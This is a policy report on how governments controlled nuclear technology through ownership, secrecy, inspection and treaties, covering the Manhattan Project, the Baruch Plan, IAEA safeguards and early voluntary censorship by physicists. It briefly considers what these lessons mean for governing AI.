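# How governments controlled, classified and inspected nuclear programmes, and what this teaches about governing other dangerous technology

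## What a nuclear weapons programme needs and what a government can control

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from nuclear reactions, starting with fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in 1945. Nine countries now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is fewer than most forecasters expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud of the funder Longview Philanthropy recalls in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

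Since the 1940s governments have used five main tools to control nuclear technology: ownership, secrecy, export control, inspection and the punishment of violators. How much each tool can do depends on what a weapons programme must obtain.

### Fission and fissile material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy, along with two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. A power reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate and turns the heat into electricity. In a weapon, the reaction multiplies until the device blows itself apart within a tiny fraction of a second. Very few materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, names plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the main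 ones in use. In this report, "fissile material" means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, though physicists use the word "fissile" slightly more broadly. No nuclear weapon can be made without one of these two materials.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about 0.72 per cent of natural uranium, 3.5 per cent of typical reactor fuel and 94 per cent of weapon-grade uranium, in the figures the US National Academies use. Enrichment raises that share. By convention, uranium is highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. There is no natural break between civilian and military enrichment, so a plant that can make reactor fuel can in principle make weapon-grade uranium too. Well over half of the total effort of reaching weapon grade goes into enriching natural uranium to the level of reactor fuel.

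Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. The spent fuel contains this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, and no one can build a weapon from it until a chemical plant separates it out, a step called reprocessing. The United States did this for its weapons at two large government sites, Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). The agency calls this amount a significant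 quantity.

### Why material has been harder to get than knowledge

Scientific journals had published the basic physics of fission before the Second World War began, and the engineering did not stay secret for long. A 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Spies had helped, which is also a sign that this kind of knowledge is hard to keep secret. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, none of them rich, later built bombs too.

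Making the material did not become easy in the same way. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass, repeating the process many times in specialised machines. Plutonium requires a reactor and then a heavily shielded chemical plant. Either route takes years and a great deal of money, and depends on parts that few firms make. Both also involve buildings and purchases, and leave traces, that outsiders have some chance of noticing. Robichaud therefore calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for nuclear weapons, and argues that the plants that make them deserve special scrutiny.

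Most states without the bomb, he also argues, weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, and several of them could have built one. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the dozen or so countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. This seems to conflict with his claim about material, but they can both be true if material determines how much money, time and risk of exposure a programme involves, while politics determines whether a government will accept them. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the Pakistani leader who said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get a bomb, was willing to. So material has been the main technical obstacle, and it has stopped governments mostly by making them reconsider whether to build a bomb.

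At the start of 2025 the world held an estimated 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. At 8 kg each, the plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities. The existing weapon states hold nearly all of the uranium, and about 1,100 tonnes of it is in weapons or available for them. By contrast, 430 tonnes of the plutonium is not available for weapons, and more than half of that comes from civilian industry in Britain and France.

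### Dual use

Those civilian tonnes are why governments could not simply ban the technology. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Reactor fuel needs enrichment, reactors produce plutonium, and some countries reprocess their spent fuel to burn the plutonium again. Hospitals use isotopes from the same industry. A government that wanted the electricity but no bombs anywhere had to permit the plants while policing what happened in them.

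Japan has no nuclear weapons, but with international consent it owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than 5,500 significant quantities, all of it lawful and under international inspection. India used its civilian breeder-reactor programme as cover to obtain a reprocessing facility that then served its weapons programme, and it described the test of its first nuclear device in 1974 as peaceful. Material also moves between the civilian and military sectors in states that have nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. France has stated that it will make any new weapons it needs from material it removed from its arsenal in the 1990s.

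States disagreed about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began, so inspectors had no clear line to guard. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, finds that most proliferation crises centred on such disagreements. Her *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that states settled the thresholds through long political, legal and technical bargaining, and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most watertight ones available.

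### What a government can act on

A nuclear weapons programme needs people, an organisation they work for, knowledge, materials, machines and a site, which outsiders may or may not know about. A government can act on each of these, and it can also change what happens to a state that cheats.

| What a government can act on | Tool | How it works in outline |
|---|---|---|
| People and organisations | Ownership | The state runs the laboratories and plants itself, or decides who may run them |
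| Information | Secrecy | The state classifies knowledge and limits who may see it |
| Materials and equipment | Export control | Suppliers need permission, and often a promise of inspection, before they sell abroad |
| Declared sites | Inspection, mainly accounting | Inspectors compare a state's books with what they count and measure |
| Undeclared sites | Inspection, with wider access and intelligence | Inspectors and other governments look for what the state has left out |
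| The consequences of cheating | Punishment | Other states impose sanctions, withdraw help or use force |

The tools depend on one another. An export rule that makes inspection a condition of sale is only as good as the inspection, and inspectors who find a violation depend on other governments to act on it. None of the tools in the table changes whether a government wants the bomb in the first place. Robichaud gives much of the credit for today's small number of nuclear states to factors that do, namely American and Soviet protection for allies that gave up nuclear ambitions and, perhaps more important, a worldwide norm against acquiring the weapons. Judging the controls by the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons therefore probably overstates their effect.

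### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace", and the IAEA was founded in 1957. His stated aim was to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. Röhrlich points to other motives too, including making nuclear development respectable despite its risks and drawing public attention away from its military side. The agency still has a mixed mandate. It promotes civilian uses, helps states with safety and security, and carries out safeguards. It defines safeguards as the technical measures it uses to verify independently that a state is keeping its legal promise not to divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons.

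This work is modest in scale. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An IAEA leaflet from the pandemic years lists 858 safeguards staff and a regular safeguards budget of €152 million. The agency has no power to guard material against theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that states regard physical protection as their own responsibility, and that the agency helps only when a state asks.

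Most of the agency's inspection rights derive from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The treaty (text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There are five: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, Article IV affirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline.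 A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Because of the division into classes, the nuclear-weapon states owe the agency no general inspection of their material, though they hold most of the world's stock. The inspection system exists to stop more states from getting the bomb, and it has never been a check on the arsenals of those that already have it. Going by IPFM's figures, about 8 tonnes of the world's highly enriched uranium and 165 tonnes of its separated plutonium are under international safeguards or monitoring. That is a little under a tenth of the total, and it includes some 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer visits.

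### Declared and undeclared activity

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which is standard for NPT members without nuclear weapons, a state reports its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, and inspectors check the report. Material and facilities that the state has reported are called declared, and those it has kept from the inspectors are called undeclared. Inspectors have to check both that the entries are correct and that nothing is missing. They can check the entries with the state's books, measuring instruments and access to the listed buildings, but to find anything missing they have to look beyond those buildings.

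For about twenty years the agency concentrated on correctness. That ended after 1991, when Iraq, an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, turned out to have a secret weapons programme. In 1995 the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should also cover completeness, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy. In 1997 it approved the model for an Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

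The wording of the agency's yearly conclusions preserves the distinction. For 2025 it concluded that "all nuclear material" had stayed in peaceful activities in 75 states. It concluded this only about declared material in another 63 states that also have an Additional Protocol in force and in 32 that do not, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The agency is still evaluating the 63 states, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes, and it lacks the means to give the wider assurance for the 32 without a protocol. The narrower conclusion does not accuse any of these 95 states of wrongdoing.

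### A short timeline

- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split uranium nuclei; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain the result within weeks.
- 1945: The United States tests a nuclear weapon in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1946: Washington proposes to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, and the plan fails.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb.
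- 1957: The IAEA begins work.
- 1968: The NPT opens for signature. It enters into force in 1970, and in 1995 its members extend it indefinitely.
- 1991: Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret programme after the Gulf War.
- 1997: The IAEA's board approves the model Additional Protocol.
- 2025–26: Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites come under attack again in the war that begins in February 2026. Iran keeps inspectors out of the damaged sites, so that the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain unknown to them, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports; Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covers the parliamentary debate that followed in November.

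### Dispersed and commercial technology

Nuclear weapons work began at a few very large sites, all in state hands, which made it easier for governments to control. Other dangerous technologies may differ in two ways. A technology is dispersed if many small actors or sites work with it, and commercial if its owners are private and seek a profit. A company with two big enrichment plants is commercial but not dispersed, while several thousand university biology laboratories are dispersed but not commercial. Dispersal mainly strains inspection and export control, because there are more places and shipments to watch and each is harder to spot. Private ownership raises other difficulties because firms have trade secrets to protect from inspectors, customers in many countries, and investors who lose money when a government refuses permission. Civilian nuclear power is partly commercial, but its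 inspectors deal with only about 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide.

Heads of AI companies such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the director of the CIA and a number of researchers now cite nuclear history as a precedent for AI, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian account of an analysis in the journal Foreign Affairs. The analysis objects that people can copy and share AI models but not uranium, and that private companies do most of the building. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

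## Government ownership of nuclear work, national and international

Government ownership was the first of the five tools, mainly because of the war. The US government wanted a bomb before Germany had one, and no company would have paid for the plants, so the government paid for them and kept them. In 1946 Congress made this arrangement law, and American officials proposed a version of it for the whole world.

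### How the Army ran the Manhattan Project

American scientists began work on a possible bomb under civilian committees. In October 1941 President Roosevelt decided to speed up the work and put the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff on the small group that would guide it. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, this in effect settled that the Army would manage the construction. The Army took over in June 1942 and ran the work through a new engineering office, the Manhattan District. Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command that September.

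The Army could not run such plants itself, so Groves hired companies to do it. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, designed, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The government owned the land, the buildings and everything made in them, and it carried the financial risk. The contractors supplied managers and skilled staff. The United States still runs its weapons laboratories in much the same way.

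In 1942 nobody could tell which method of making fissile material would work, so Groves and his scientific advisers built several at full scale at the same time. Oak Ridge had three plants that enriched uranium by different methods, and the project ended up using them in sequence to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Paying for four routes in case some of them failed made sense because the government cared far more about speed than cost.

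The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, more than $30 billion in today's money. It employed around 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, most of them in construction. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. Owning Oak Ridge and Hanford therefore gave the government control of most of the expensive work.

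Groves tried to extend this control abroad by joining the British in buying up uranium ore, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, to monopolise the world's high-grade deposits (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). He believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and could not use it quickly without a revolution in extraction techniques.

### The Soviet project

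The Soviet Union had a small bomb programme during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science. Beria could give the project priority for labour and supplies, and prisoners from his camps did much of the building.

The Soviet work took place in closed cities, new towns that appeared on no public map and that outsiders could enter only with a permit. The weapon designers worked at Sarov. The first plutonium came from a site in the Urals now called Ozyorsk, and the first large enrichment plant stood at what is now Novouralsk. The American towns of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos also began as fenced, government-owned towns, but Oak Ridge opened its gates in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957, while the three Soviet towns are still closed.

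American officials did not think the Soviet Union could build a bomb soon. Zaidi and Dafoe report that analysts initially assumed it had little ability to work on the different parts of a bomb in parallel, and that in 1948 Groves described the industrial gap as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The Soviet Union also found uranium in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany, so the American attempt to own the world's ore did little to delay the Soviet programme.

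The American and Soviet governments held opposite views of private property, but they organised nuclear work in nearly the same way, with a single owner, a chief who reported to the highest level of government, and a few large sites. They differed in how they treated the people who did the work. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946 because DuPont wanted to leave after the war, but Soviet plant directors could not choose to leave.

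### American law from monopoly to licences

The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946 and transferred the whole American nuclear programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist writes that Congress wanted controls unlike any others because it regarded atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. He is explaining the act's secrecy rules, but the same reasoning applied to ownership, because a privately owned reactor would have produced plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

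Under the act, the commission owned all fissile material in the country, whoever produced it, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium but needed a licence to sell the ore. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for producing fissile material or for weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation. The commission could compel holders of other atomic patents to license competitors. Companies could work in the field as contractors but had almost nothing of their own to sell.

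A government that owns its nuclear work has few outsiders to check it. Congress set up a joint committee of both houses to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The commission's first report to Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) promised the committee an account of the commission's properties, contracts, personnel and finances.

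Eight years later Congress began to take the monopoly apart.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 | Act of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owns all of it | The government still owns all of it, but licensed firms may use it | Licensed firms may own it |
| Reactors | The government owns all but small research reactors | Licensed firms may build, own and run them | No change |
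| Patents | None for producing fissile material or for weapons | Available for civilian inventions, with compulsory licensing in some cases; none for weapons | No change |

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the United States had no monopoly left to protect. Generating electricity from reactors looked feasible, and American manufacturers wanted to build them. The Eisenhower administration preferred private investment to a public power programme and did not want other countries to buy their first reactors from the Soviet Union or Britain. An essay in The National Interest (2025) treats the 1954 act as the domestic counterpart of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and concludes from the two that a country facing a rival great power needs clear, central rules that encourage commercial development. But commercial development in the 1950s needed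 more than clear rules. The government also lent companies their fuel, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability for accidents because they would not build reactors without a cap.

In the speech, Eisenhower suggested a limited form of international ownership, in which the nuclear powers would hand over part of their fissile material to a new agency that would store, guard and distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency became the IAEA, but it never held much material. The United States found it more useful to supply research reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries, which the 1954 act allowed, and other suppliers did the same. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, judges that the initiative probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it also produced many of the most important parts of today's system for preventing that spread.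 Both judgements are plausible, because the agreements that gave countries reactors and training also made them promise peaceful use and, in many cases, accept inspection.

By 1964 American utilities were ordering reactors as ordinary commercial purchases. The commission did not want to finance the fuel stock of a growing industry, and it could control the material by deciding who received a licence. Congress therefore let companies own their fuel. The government kept the country's enrichment plants, which performed the step that matters most for a weapon. A utility in the 1970s owned its uranium but had to send it to a government plant for enrichment. In the 1990s the government leased the plants to a public corporation and then sold the corporation.

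### The case for an international owner

The most ambitious ownership scheme, a world monopoly, dates from early 1946, when Congress was still debating the domestic law. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A group of five wrote it in a little over seven weeks for a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. The other three were executives of New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric, so most of the group came from private industry.

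They started from a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and building a bomb required largely the same industry that countries wanted anyway to raise their standard of living. Secrecy could therefore delay other countries but not stop them.

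*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that as long as nations run their own nuclear plants, the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard". The five men had started with the idea of a treaty that banned the bomb, with inspectors to check that nations used their plants only for peaceful work, but they gave it up. The same plant can serve peaceful or military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. They would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few good engineers would take a job that consisted only of policing. Governments would also compete to build plants and suspect one another's motives, which would put the inspectors under more pressure than any system of policing could bear.

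*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. It classed as dangerous all work with raw materials, the plants that produce fissile material, and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies would keep the rest under licence from the authority, including power reactors of a safe type and most research.

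Violations are easier to identify when only an international authority may mine uranium. Finding a national mine proves nothing if countries may mine for peaceful purposes, but under the authority's monopoly "the mere fact" of such a mine would be illegal, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says. Other governments would be warned without having to argue about what the ore was for. The same applies to enrichment plants. The authority's staff would also be better placed than any force of inspectors to notice secret work, because they would be prospecting and running plants themselves. The report acknowledges that some risk would remain, to be compared with the risk of letting every nation arm.

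A country could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil, so the authority would distribute plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance between nations. A seizure would be an unmistakable sign of warlike intent, and other countries would have plants on their own soil that they could use to respond. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore offers protection against a surprise attack with atomic weapons, though a determined government could still openly break out of the controls.

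*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* wrongly assumed that fissile material could be "denatured", meaning treated so that it would run a reactor but not make a bomb. Its case that licensed power reactors would be safe rested partly on this assumption. The government could not publish the technical facts, and a follow-up statement printed with the report tried to clear up public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could give. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing is not technically possible. Without it, much more of the civilian industry would have counted as dangerous, and nations would have had to give up more.

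The transition to international control was the hardest part politically. The United States would disclose its knowledge and hand over its plants in stages, leaving the construction of the bomb itself until last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed to debate the plan might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year effort to build a bomb by up to a year. Barnard and colleagues set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs, and the committee stressed that the decision to stop remained American.

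### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). He had kept the plan's international authority but changed its other provisions.

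Baruch's best-known change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. The earlier plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article. Baruch also wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto in atomic matters. He asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up very little itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

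Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence. This attracted less attention than the veto, but it weakened the original argument, because once private companies may mine uranium, a mine is no longer a danger signal in itself. Inspectors again have to establish what it is for.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposed treaty that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would see that states followed the agreement, both under the Security Council, where the veto still applied. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before any serious system of control existed. Baruch had proposed nearly the reverse order, starting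 with Soviet disclosure and ending with American disarmament.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, since nothing could take effect without Soviet consent. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its nuclear programme during the talks.

### Why the plan failed

Many contemporaries blamed Baruch. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his fight over the veto was pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and no UN vote would prevent or authorise that. Baruch had also pressed the issue so hard in public that he had little room to compromise. His conduct helps to explain why the talks went badly, but the Acheson-Lilienthal plan might also have failed, since under it too the United States would have given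 up its bombs last.

There is good evidence that Stalin would have refused the American plan however it was drafted. Zaidi and Dafoe cite historians who find that he was fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice.

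American support was not deep either. Officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe and hoped it would give them diplomatic leverage. Many expected the United States to stay ahead for years. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda.

Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet plants were, a problem that neither government could have solved by changing the wording of an agreement. The Soviet Union had reason to fear how the Americans might use that information. Several American generals and well-known commentators argued in these years for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The United States held 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and had little idea where to aim them, so the locations would have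 been very useful to it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each probably enough to produce it alone. They think better informed and more open policymaking would not have changed the result. Changing it would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or real military parity between the two powers. They also find it remarkable that the idea got as far as it did, and infer that a shocking new technology can win official support for schemes that would normally look naive, although the support may be cynical and short-lived.

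A RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and others (2025) emphasises fairness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports its finding that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. On this account, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. However, the NPT is itself unequal, and almost every state has still joined it, perhaps because the two strongest powers were both on the favoured side. The 1946 plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept the inferior position when it was a great power with an army in the middle of Europe and a bomb programme under way.

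All of these lessons rest on one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and they add that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend learning from how people reasoned and bargained, and giving less weight to the fact that the plan failed. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so claims about what Stalin would have accepted deserve more caution than claims about what Truman's officials wanted.

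The defeat of the Baruch Plan was not the only cause of the nuclear arms race. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and in March 1946 Barnard and colleagues were already writing of an atomic arms race that had been launched. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study published after the Moscow arms agreements of 1972, nevertheless presents the arms race as the sequel to the plan's defeat.

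### Few sites and one customer

Ownership gave governments a good deal of control while it lasted. The United States could pay for several technical routes at once and decide where all its fissile material went. From 1946 to 1964, no American company could lawfully own such material, so none could sell it abroad, and the government had no shareholders to compensate when policy changed.

The drawback of government ownership was that the owner supervised itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet plutonium site in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The government did not publicly admit this until 1989. The clean-up of Hanford continues.

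Government ownership depended on there being few sites in the 1940s and, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, on the technology's economic value still being unclear. A government that took over the plants had almost no private owners to buy out, and it could put a fence and an army officer at each one. The companies at Oak Ridge and Hanford had no buyer for fissile material except the government and no product line to protect, so they lost little when the law forbade them to own what they made.

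Once electric utilities became a second kind of customer, the government monopoly gave way within about ten years, although the material was as dangerous as before. In Western Europe, where the industry already has private users, public ownership is largely formal. Under its 1957 treaty, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) owns the civilian fissile material in its member states, but companies that lawfully hold the material have an unlimited right to use it. Day to day, the companies are controlled through licences, accounts and inspections. A state-run AI project would face private owners and paying customers from the first day.

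## How nuclear information was classified and how well secrecy worked

Physicists began nuclear secrecy in 1939 without any government asking them to, three years before the Army took over the American bomb project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* (2021) covers the American side, describes how this voluntary censorship gave way to secrecy run by civilian officials, then by the Army, and finally under a permanent law. He told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and that even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

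### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea, got the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The idea of secret science was also alien to them.

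After the discovery of fission, whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission releases. Szilard had moved to New York, where he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 reconstruction from the participants' papers, reports that Fermi replied "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, that he might later cable a proposal to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

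The Columbia physicists found the same thing that month, as German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into asking Physical Review to hold the Columbia papers, and at the end of March the group cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt established who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. A rival group in Washington and two leading British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along.

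Joliot declined. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years off and that privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research.

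The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's longer study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot's paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that Joliot's paper set off government-backed research into nuclear energy. This is easier to defend, since most of the early work was meant to find out whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible.

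Szilard tried again in 1940 to keep fission research secret. The US government's uranium committee was not interested, and an admiral at one of its meetings told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design, and Fermi's superior at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the journals to send all fission papers to a committee of scientists before publication, and within weeks American fission research had disappeared from print. APS News (2024) reports that the editor of Physical Review released a list of 18 withheld items in March 1946.

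The carbon measurement is the best evidence that this censorship did some good. German scientists made the same measurement later in 1940 and got it wrong. They gave up on graphite (a form of carbon) for their reactors and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

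The voluntary system also depended on authors noticing that their work was dangerous. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium because they had not seen its connection with fission, and British scientists protested. Neptunium was the first step on the route to plutonium that Turner had kept secret.

Halting publication could also reveal secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Stalin began a small programme that winter. An archivist's summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Beria attributes the decision to both pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence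 reports, so Flerov's warning was one of several.

### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information needed for their task. Civilian scientists introduced it, although it is usually associated with Groves. The National Defense Research Committee, which the engineer Vannevar Bush chaired from June 1940, adopted the rule to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, according to Quist's chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The committee's secretary later thought that such a rigid rule had been unnecessary.

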